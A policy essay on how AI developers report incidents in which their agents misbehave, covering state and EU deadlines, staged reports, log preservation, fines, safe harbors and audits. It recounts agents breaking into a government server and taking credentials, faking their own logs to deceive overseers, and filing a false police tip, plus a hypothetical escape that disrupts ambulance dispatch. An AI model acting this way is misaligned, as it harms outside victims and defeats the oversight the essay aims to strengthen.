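Suppose that in March 2027, a developer is testing an agent built on a model it already sells in America and Europe. The agent escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used server software and disrupts the ambulance dispatch systems of Chicago and Lyon. The delays leave two patients seriously injured, and the agent still has access to both systems. The injuries make this a critical safety incident in the three states and probably a serious incident in the EU.

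The developer should first telephone the dispatch centers and tell them which accounts and servers the agent has used, how to shut it out, and which records it may have changed. Police and hospitals in both cities need to know that the systems are unreliable, so that they can send ambulances some other way. None of them needs to know about the model's training.

Next, CISA and the maker of the server software need an exact description of the flaw, which few other people should see until a fix is ready. Rival developers need a same-day warning to disconnect any test environment that uses the software. An industry body could send the warning without naming the developer or giving details of the attack.

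Cal OES, DIGIT, the Illinois authorities and the AI Office need to know who has been hurt, whether the agent is still active and what the developer is doing about it. CAISSI needs the logs, the agent's instructions and some information about its training to judge whether other models would behave the same way. That analysis can wait until the agent has stopped. Residents of the two cities need to hear about the ambulance delays immediately, but a public account of the flaw should wait until it is repaired.

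The developer shouldn't have to write a different report for each authority while its agent is still loose. California and New York ask for the same few facts, so they could agree on a common form without waiting for Congress. The form could have a short first page and separate attachments about the flaw, the victims and the model. A shared portal would send each authority the first page and only the attachments it needs. Because the developer would address the report to every authority, Cal OES would not need permission to forward it to New York or Brussels.

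A federal version would be even simpler if the states designated it as a substitute for their own, though developers would have to tell DIGIT before using it in New York. European authorities would still have to agree to accept the same form.

Copies of the same page would also have different legal protection. California's exemption from public records requests covers the report that Cal OES holds, but not the copy in a federal agency or a French dispatch center. The developer should expect the first page to become public, so it should put its candid analysis in the attachments. The working attack should stay off the portal, because a database of unfixed flaws from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

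## Setting the deadlines and the contents of a report

Even with a common form, the law has to set a deadline for the developer to send it. Summaries of the reporting laws often give only the length of the deadline and omit its starting point. The starting point can matter more, because the developer has more control over it.

| Rule | Length | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident | California Legislature |
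| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has | New York State Senate |
| Both states, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California Legislature; New York State Senate |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Code of Practice, safety chapter |

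### How a developer can delay the starting point

California's law doesn't explain what "discovering" an incident means. A developer could argue that an engineer who reads a strange log has discovered only strange behavior, and that the company discovers a *critical safety incident* only when it concludes that every element of the definition is met. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the developer's lawyers could spend weeks debating whether the agents' deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

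New York's second starting point, reasonable belief, is harder to delay, but the text joins it to the first with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one governs. A developer might claim that it complied by reporting within 72 hours of its formal determination, even if it had formed a reasonable belief earlier. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the second starting point useless, but adding "whichever is earlier" would settle the question.

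Suppose an engineer confirms on March 3, 2027, that an agent falsified its logs, and the developer's lawyers conclude on March 31 that this was a critical safety incident. If the facts supported a reasonable belief on March 3 that such an incident had occurred, the New York report is due on March 6. If the deadline runs from the lawyers' conclusion, the report is due on April 3 in New York and April 15 in California. Changing the starting point moves New York's deadline by 28 days, more than twice the 12-day difference between the two states' reporting periods.

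A developer can gain even more time by not investigating. If nobody opens the logs after an alert, the developer may never learn enough to start either state's deadline. It's also unclear whose knowledge counts. A company whose staff noticed a problem but didn't escalate it, as happened at OpenAI in late May, might say that its management knew nothing. A reporting law should state that an employee's or contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's.

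The EU Code's deadlines depend on whether the developer's model was involved in the incident, which the developer still has to investigate. They also apply when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm. Providers outside the Code must report "without undue delay", which leaves room to argue about how long they have and when that period starts.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap by setting a deadline for the investigation itself. A developer could have five days after an alert to decide whether an incident had occurred, and if it was still unsure, it would have to report a suspected incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would detect an intrusion like the Australian one described below and page staff for urgent review. The five days could conveniently start when staff are paged.

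A shared starting point for the deadline would also reduce the disadvantage of reporting first. In late July 2026, Irregular told several developers about the same kind of incident. If each had had 72 hours from Irregular's notice to report, their reports would have arrived within days of each other and no developer would have stood out for long. If the deadline had run from each developer's own determination, the one that investigated fastest would have reported first, and the others could have watched how the authorities treated it.

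### The Australian portal and the Philadelphia tip

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian Eastern time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Accounts give different dates because it was still June 18 in California. The agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When it had trouble finding the figure, it found a way to run commands on the server.

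Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during the review of old test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the gap was 83 days within either time zone.

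OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to decide what to do and notify the agency. The timeline gives no date for the decision, but sending an email takes minutes, so almost all of the 29 days must have gone to investigation, internal discussion or inaction.

The government then took about 36 hours to read OpenAI's email, which had gone to an address meant for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the website offline that evening, at least 34 days after OpenAI documented a way to break into it. A criminal could have found the same flaw in that time. Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until September 19.

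The Philadelphia case was less serious. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false murder tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). A spam filter had already stopped the tip from reaching investigators. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's report to them.

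The dates below show when each deadline would have expired if it had started on the day the developer found the incident. The Australian column uses Australian dates.

| | Medicare website | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | June 19 | July 18 |
| Developer finds it | By August 12 | September 28 |
| 24 hours | August 13 | September 29 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | August 15 | October 1 |
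| 5 days, the EU Code's tier for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | Not applicable |
| 15 days, as in California and the EU Code's slowest tier | August 27 | October 13 |
| Developer notifies the affected agency | September 10 | October 7 |

OpenAI's notice would have missed every deadline, California's by 14 days. Anthropic's notice would have met California's deadline with six days to spare but missed New York's by six days. The 24-hour deadline probably wouldn't have applied to either case, since neither posed an obvious imminent risk of death or serious injury.

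None of these rules necessarily required a report. New York's law was not yet in force, neither event is known to have injured anyone, and the false tip was aimed at the police, so it falls outside the deception category. It is doubtful that the European rules applied to either test.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and had not yet told the police. Orr's statement may have been accurate, because the tip was not a breach of a computer system. A promise to report quickly therefore needs to define which events must be reported, as well as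 set a deadline.

### What the state and European reports contain

California and New York require their reporting forms to include the same four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer can finish such a report quickly, but a complete one may tell the reader very little. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI could have described it as "a model in training gained access to non-public files on a government statistics server". That description leaves out that the agent had already tried and failed to get restricted data from another Australian agency, and that the model lacked some of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products.

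The second item may also discourage early reports. A developer has to explain why its own incident meets a legal definition, and its lawyers may see that explanation as an admission. A report would be easier to file if it listed the facts and let the developer mark the incident as "suspected".

The EU Code requires a much fuller account. A signatory must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the signatory has done or plans to do in response. It must also analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and any failure of safeguards, and describe related patterns such as near misses.

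A report that set out the chain of events would have included the earlier attempt in Australia. A root-cause analysis of the Philadelphia incident would have shown that Anthropic told the model never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not tell it to avoid submitting forms. Other developers could then check their own instructions for the same gap, which they couldn't do if they learned only that a model had sent a false tip.

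Developers don't have to supply all of this at once. Under the Code, they update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. The reporting rules therefore allow it to leave a mistake uncorrected, although both states separately restrict misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

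### Speed, accuracy and containment

A report filed very quickly will sometimes be wrong. A developer may name the wrong model or miss a second victim, and an authority that acts on the report may shut down a system unnecessarily. The developer will also worry that investigators will treat an early mistake as a lie.

But a slow report can be wrong too. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). A briefing for the Australian minister repeated this before OpenAI corrected it in a later statement, quoted by IT-Online, that listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. Waiting twenty-nine days had not prevented the mistake. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to state in a first notice that it had not finished checking for credentials.

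OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, drew a similar lesson at the October hearing, saying it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Anthropic's October report shows how a developer can do this. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the company thought its model had been generating example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but warned that further analysis might change its view. The police could have had the text of the tip and the time of submission on September 28, without waiting for a view on the model's intentions.

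The need to contain an active agent is a good reason to delay a detailed report, because the engineers who understand the agent best should be shutting it down. The first notice should therefore be short enough for someone else to write in an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's policy for publishing incidents puts those affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication can be sensible while a flaw is unrepaired, but that doesn't justify delaying a private notice to the owner of the affected system.

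### A first notice, an update and a final report

A staged report can warn people early without requiring the developer to explain the incident right away. The deadlines below combine New York's 72-hour deadline with the later stages in the EU Code.

| Stage | Due | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to suspect an incident; 24 hours if an agent still has access or someone is in danger | Time of the event and of the first alert; what the agent did; affected systems and people; whether it is still active; steps taken to stop it; when the developer told the victims; what it has not yet checked; a contact who will answer at any hour |
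| Update | 15 days after the first notice, then every four weeks; within 24 hours for an error that could affect someone's safety or security | Corrections; a dated chain of events; the model and whether it is public; its instructions, tools and safeguards; other victims; results of a search for similar behavior |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution, and no later than six months after the first notice unless the authority agrees | Root cause; why detection took as long as it did; completed and planned fixes; tests of those fixes; related near misses; where the developer keeps the evidence; a summary that rivals can read |

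The six-month limit prevents a developer from avoiding the final report by never declaring the incident resolved. In a case as simple as the Philadelphia tip, the developer could complete every field within a few days and file a single document.

The developer gives the times of both the event and the first alert in its first notice, so the authority can see how long detection took and how long the developer then waited to report. A developer that detects incidents slowly needs better monitoring, but if it detects them quickly and reports them weeks later, its managers or lawyers are more likely to be the cause of the delay.

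The developer should also have to get an acknowledgement from the recipient, and telephone if none arrives within a few hours. Governments would have to publish an address that trained staff watch around the clock. Otherwise, a developer could meet its deadline by sending an urgent warning to an inbox where it might go unread among hoaxes.

The final report should list fixes that an authority can check later. GovAI's September brief recommends requiring developers to plan how they will correct failures and then checking that they have made the changes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and switched to stored copies of web pages. An authority could ask for a test showing that an agent can no longer reach a live website.

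### Preserving the evidence

Nobody can write a reliable final report if the developer has deleted the logs. The GovAI brief recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The federal practices of October 2026 give a detailed list. According to the National Law Review, they advise developers to keep, as far as an investigation requires:

- the model's weights and *checkpoints*, which are saved versions from earlier in training
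- the test environment and its network logs
- the actions the agent tried to take, including those that controls rejected
- time-stamped records of its reasoning and use of tools, in a form that is difficult to alter

The rejected actions can show whether an agent reached an outside system on its first attempt or after hundreds of failures. Checkpoints let investigators test whether the behavior began at a particular stage of training. The practices also recommend keeping agents away from the logs and having people, along with models from a different family, check the main facts. Those precautions would have been useful at Hugging Face, where the agents faked some of their own records.

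If developers had to preserve evidence only after discovering an incident, they would often have deleted it already. If OpenAI and Anthropic had automatically deleted their logs after 30 days, they probably wouldn't have found either the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip. OpenAI told the October hearing that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025, so requiring developers to keep ordinary logs for at least one year seems reasonable. The EU Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only after someone has recognized the incident.

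OpenAI's review covered "billions" of agent runs, and saving a full copy of the model and its environment for each would be expensive and impractical. A law could require developers to keep a compact record of network requests and tool use for every run with internet access, and to save a full copy once an alert indicates a possible incident.

Containment can destroy this evidence. The federal practices recommend that developers discard each test environment after one use and rebuild any environment an agent has compromised. Both steps make it harder for an agent to leave something behind, but they can also erase the record of what it did. Where possible, the developer should cut the environment off from the network, copy it and then shut it down. If the agent is endangering people and copying would take time, the developer should shut the environment down first and record what evidence was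 lost.

The preserved files may also contain a victim's passwords or personal data. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident. In the Australian case, a complete log might include the credentials the agent retrieved. OpenAI would need to keep enough of the log to prove what its model took, but it could encrypt the credentials, limit who can open them and tell Services Australia to replace them immediately.

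## Penalties, legal protection and finding unreported incidents

A developer that cares only about profit will report an incident on time if it expects silence to cost more than reporting. If fines are the only cost of silence, it will report when the expected penalty *pF* (the chance of detection times the fine) is greater than *C*, the cost of reporting.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in legal fees, lost sales and staff time. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, so even a developer certain of being caught would save money by not reporting. New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for later violations, which is still less than the cost of reporting. The EU can charge 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer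 with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, so the expected fine exceeds the cost of reporting once the chance of detection passes about 1.7%.

Being caught usually costs more than the fine, though, because the developer may still face the lawsuits and lost sales it hoped to avoid. If exposure costs the full $10 million as well as the fine, the developer reports when *p*(*C* + *F*) is greater than *C*. The table gives the detection rate needed under each assumption and includes the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would count each day of a violation separately.

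| Rule | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed, counting only the fine | Detection rate needed if exposure also costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | None is enough | 91% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | None is enough | 77% |
| FRONTIER Act, report 100 days late | $100 million | 10% | 9% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.6% |

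A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The American fines would work better if reporting were already normal, since reporting cost much less in the five-developer example when every firm did it. If the cost fell to $2 million, a $3 million fine with a 67% detection rate would be enough by itself to make reporting worthwhile.

The EU's fine is less of a threat than the table suggests, because $600 million is the maximum. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It also allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the detection rate would have to be 17%.

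For a fine to apply, the developer must also have had a duty to report the incident. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, casts doubt on whether the Act can be relied on to compel such reports. Suppose the Commission has a 5% chance of finding a hidden incident, and the developer sees a 20% chance that a court would consider it reportable. The expected fine is then $6 million, and the developer stays silent. If the definition of a reportable incident plainly covered it, the expected fine would be $30 million, with the same maximum fine.

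### What fines leave out

A large developer that conceals an incident could violate SB 53 in three ways, by failing to file the report, ignoring the response plan in its own safety framework and misleading the public about the risk. At up to $1 million per violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. Schwarcz and Wolff, writing on the Institute for Law & AI's website, note that the $1 million ceiling applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They describe the law's limited focus on liability as deliberate. The ceiling applies only to the state's penalty, so victims can still sue for more.

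Developers also face laws unrelated to reporting. In October, Jay Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to existing product-liability law.

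It is unclear whether existing law covers a runaway agent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US hacking statute), the FTC's powers or a new federal law. The Act punishes intentional access without permission, but prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended the break-in. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's reliance on liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

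Managers may also worry less about a fine on the company than about a penalty on themselves. The state laws fine only the developer, but in extreme cases a manager who decided to stay silent can be prosecuted under general criminal law. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony after he hid a 2016 data breach from the agency. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. A reporting law could require a named executive to sign each report, and each periodic statement that there was nothing to report, so that investigators would know who was responsible if either was false.

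Many engineers would also refuse to hide an escape, whatever the fine. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for AI development to slow down, and people who feel that strongly seem unlikely to keep quiet about a serious incident. This raises *p*, because a company will struggle to keep a secret that a dozen unhappy employees know. The effect is probably weaker for an ambiguous incident, when each engineer can assume that the lawyers have looked into it.

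### What a safe harbor should cover

Governments can also offer a *safe harbor*, which shields a developer from some legal consequences if it reports in time and in good faith. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes conventional liability as a "stick" and immunity as a "carrot" that a government can offer in exchange for outside audits and greater openness.

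Relief from fines is the easiest protection to justify. If an agent's escape violated the developer's safety framework, the state could waive the fine for a developer that reported the escape within 72 hours. But this would take at most $1 million per violation off a $10 million reporting cost, so in the American states the waiver alone would persuade few developers to report.

Keeping the report out of court would help more, because the developer's lawyers worry about lawsuits. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, bars the use of a company's report as evidence in a lawsuit and stops regulators from basing an enforcement action on the report alone. It doesn't protect records that the company would have created anyway. With a similar rule for AI incidents, an engineer could write frankly about what went wrong, and a victim's lawyers could still demand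 the logs.

Immunity from civil suits would be the most valuable protection for developers and is the hardest to justify. Such protection could extend to catastrophes. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports.

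Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, arguing in part that it would still let people and businesses in Illinois have the technology. The company also said it would prefer a federal framework to inconsistent state rules. SB 3444 is separate from the reporting law that Illinois enacted in July. It would reward developers for publishing documents before anything had gone wrong, not for reporting incidents. It would also protect them from lawsuits over the largest harms, where victims most need compensation.

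Immunity for developers could also shift the cost to other companies. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) said that after an attack by a rogue agent, plaintiffs could sue the company that created the agent, the one that deployed it or the one it breached. If the developer were immune, a hospital whose records an escaped agent had copied might have to pay for a mistake in the developer's test environment.

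A reasonable safe harbor would therefore protect the report and reduce the fines, but exclude:

- harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly
- reports that are late, knowingly false or missing important facts the developer had
- damage that continues because the developer failed to act after reporting
- repeat incidents from a fault that the developer had promised to fix
- victims' claims for compensation
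- logs and other records that exist independently of the report

The developer should also have to notify the victims before it can claim legal protection. Otherwise, it could protect itself by reporting the incident to a confidential state office while the victims' passwords remained exposed.

A state could try these terms in a pilot lasting, say, two years. It could measure success by the share of known incidents that victims, journalists or researchers exposed before the developer reported them. That is a better measure than the total number of reports, which would also rise if incidents became more common. If the share didn't fall, the state would be giving up fines for very little in return.

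### The White House recommendation of November 2026

The Super Intelligence Force proposed temporary legal relief on November 12, but accounts differ on whom it would protect.

Bloomberg reported, according to Shorouk News, that task force officials urged federal agencies to relax their liability policies for cybersecurity incidents so that AI companies would report serious ones. Under the proposal, agencies would limit liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information. Semafor had reported details of the meeting earlier. A Chinese account, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), also describes the proposal as leniency for AI developers, and specifies that the limit would apply to regulatory action.

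Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports instead that the relief is for companies attacked when AI overwhelms their defenses. He quotes the task force on organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". CNA, citing an official statement, likewise says the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward without fear of legal consequences, and lists reporting standards for AI developers as a separate topic.

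Geller's version is better supported because it quotes the task force and fits the official statement, whereas the other accounts rely on a single unnamed official. Under that version, a bank hacked by an AI agent would get relief, but the agent's developer might not. The policy would then mainly help detect incidents, since a bank that reports an attack may reveal an incident the developer had missed or hidden.

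Under either reading, the agencies can ignore the recommendation, and it has no effect on state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A 12-month limit also leaves open whether an agency can take action in month thirteen over an attack that a company reported in month eleven.

Relief for prompt reporting could work alongside the task force's October threats against late reporting if developers knew the consequences of each. But the task force has not yet specified a penalty for hiding an incident or said what developers would gain by reporting promptly.

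### Whether legal protection weakens deterrence

A developer that won't have to pay for an escape has less reason to prevent one. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC makes a broader case against limiting liability. It opposes a Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to take action against them, and thinks the timing is bad because AI is adding to the threats to data security.

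A safe harbor gives up less deterrence when hidden incidents rarely come to light. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $50 million in legal claims if it became known, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of becoming known. The developer will hide it, because hiding it costs $5 million on average and reporting it costs $50 million. The threat of liability therefore gives the developer only a $5 million incentive to prevent the incident. If a safe harbor cuts the legal cost of a reported incident to $4 million, the developer will report it. Deterrence falls by only a fifth, and the authorities learn about the incident.

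If 80% of hidden incidents become known, hiding one costs $40 million on average. The same safe harbor would then reduce deterrence by 90%, although cutting the cost of reporting to $39 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding. A government can therefore justify generous protection while it is bad at finding hidden incidents, but it should reduce that protection as its detection improves, which is a good reason to give any safe harbor an end date.

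A company that never learns of an intrusion can't sue over it, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. They would have been better off with a notice and a report that they couldn't use in court than with silence. This justifies keeping the report out of court, but not taking away the victims' right to sue, because they could still use the logs and their own records as evidence.

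The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers rather than immunity. Under its model bill, victims of catastrophic harm from a developer's model would not have to prove that the model was defective. A developer that released a model's weights would remain responsible for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer puts itself at risk by admitting in a report that its engineers ignored a warning. Strict liability would make that admission matter much less, but it would give the developer a stronger reason to deny that its model caused the harm at all. It might therefore lead to franker explanations of acknowledged incidents and more disputes over who caused them. It would also do little for incidents like those of 2026, which were far from catastrophic.

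### Telling a hidden incident from a missed one

Both fines and safe harbors depend on someone finding incidents that developers don't report. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a regulator that requires firms to report security breaches, audits the firms and penalizes those that failed to report. They assume that firms have little reason to report on their own, and that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it.

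Even with optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, Laube and Böhme find that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm. A penalty for concealing breaches also falls on firms that honestly missed one, and a penalty small enough to be fair to those firms may not deter concealment.

Outsiders can confuse not knowing about an incident with hiding it. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, says Anthropic hid the false murder tip from the police for more than two months. Anthropic says it had known about the tip for only nine days.

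This problem may be less severe for AI developers than in the model, because their internal records often show who knew what. If a monitoring system sent an alert and engineers discussed it in a chat channel, an investigator can read the conversation. Some cases will still fall between deciding to hide an incident and completely failing to notice one, as when the OpenAI team didn't escalate its warning signs in late May.

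A law can reduce the difficulty by penalizing poor monitoring separately from failure to report. A developer that never searched its logs would pay a moderate fine for that, whether or not an incident later came to light. It would pay a much larger fine if records showed that staff knew about an incident the company didn't report. The smaller fine would also give developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

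### Employees, auditors and victims

Employees are often the first to know about an incident. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. But an employee who reported that an agent had copied a few hundred rows of another company's data would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law, because that incident was not catastrophic.

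Protection from dismissal may not persuade an engineer whose shares are worth millions to report a hidden incident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. A single California fine can't exceed $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, compared with $180 million for a $600 million fine. Low fines therefore also limit how much a government could pay people to expose incidents.

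Outside audits will provide a more regular check. Illinois's yearly audits don't start until 2028, but CNA reports that the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards by January 31, 2027, for internal controls meant to stop models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways.

An audit doesn't raise the chance of a fine if the auditor reports only to the company. According to MeriTalk, Kupor suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. A board that learned of a hidden incident might order the company to report it, but directors also answer to shareholders, who might prefer silence. The law should require the auditor to report the incident to the state if the company hasn't done so within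 a few days.

Auditors also need to search the logs for signs of an incident, because a random sample is likely to miss rare ones. Anthropic found three serious incidents among 141,006 test runs. If each had occurred in a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one, and would have had to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Searching for every run that contacted an outside address would be much faster, and an automated system could do most of it. A contract that lets the auditor see only a sample chosen by the developer is close to useless for finding such incidents.

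Victims sometimes find incidents that everyone else has missed, but they may not know whose model was responsible, as when Hugging Face announced its breach. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Developers could, for example, send all their agents' internet traffic through published addresses, so that a company could look up an intruder's address. An agent that escaped through another route couldn't be traced this way, so developers would still have to search their own logs when a victim asked.

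### Investigations that the developer doesn't control

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, but its terms excluded some of the questions a regulator would ask first. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were or how effectively it had responded. They also agreed not to examine whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew.

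Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report left out OpenAI's organizational failures. The limits don't make the findings wrong, and the evidence of faked logs was unwelcome to OpenAI. But the report doesn't show whether the company hid the warning signs in May or failed to understand them, and a fine for concealment would depend on that.

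GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and points out that the EU's rules don't require them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary reports are insufficient and wants mandatory reporting combined with the ability to investigate.

The European Commission already has some of the necessary powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider that refuses. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to inspect a developer's logs, although California's Attorney General can investigate suspected violations.

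An investigation is independent only if an authority chooses the investigators and decides what they may examine. The investigators would need staff messages and interviews as well as the agents' logs. Engineers will speak more freely if prosecutors can't use their interviews, so a state may want one team to study the causes and another to decide on penalties. The second team could still obtain the original records itself.

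### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A regulator can use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones.

Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year. Victims, journalists and researchers independently find 10, including 4 of the 12 that developers reported. Developers therefore reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total would be 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents between them, so another 12 would be on neither list.

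The method assumes that a developer is equally likely to report an incident whether or not outsiders can find it. This is doubtful, because a developer has more reason to report an incident that will probably come out anyway. Suppose there are 50 incidents, of which 20 left traces on public websites and 30 happened inside private systems. Developers report 10 of the visible incidents but only 2 of the private ones. Outsiders find 8 of the visible incidents and 2 of the private ones. About 4 incidents will appear on both lists, and the formula will again give a total of 30 instead of 50.

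The estimate could also be too high, because researchers may not bother to publish an incident that a developer has already announced, which would reduce the overlap. Small numbers add to the uncertainty. If the lists shared 3 incidents instead of 4, the estimate would be 40, and if they shared 5, it would be 24.

A regulator that uses the method must apply one definition of an incident to both lists and know which entries describe the same event. Cal OES could do this with the original reports, but outsiders with only an anonymized summary couldn't. Additional lists from auditors or whistleblowers would help show whether some kinds of incident were consistently missing from developers' reports.

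California can't yet estimate, even roughly, how many incidents go unreported. Neither Cal OES nor any developer appears to have publicly announced a critical safety incident report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, according to Mission Local. An absence of reports could mean that no incident has qualified since then, or that developers have ignored the law. Capture-recapture can't tell which is true when one of the lists is empty.

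The first Cal OES summary is due in January 2027, when the Attorney General must also start producing a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. If employees have reported qualifying incidents that are missing from the Cal OES summary, the state will have its first evidence that developers are hiding incidents.

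## What mandatory reporting has achieved in other industries

AI reporting laws are too new to have produced much evidence, but aircraft operators in the United States have had to report accidents for decades, and companies began having to disclose data breaches in the 2000s. These records show what has persuaded people to report and how much firms lost when they disclosed bad news. They don't cleanly test the first-mover problem, because nobody seems to have compared firms' losses from reporting before and after their rivals also had to report.

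### Two reporting systems in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

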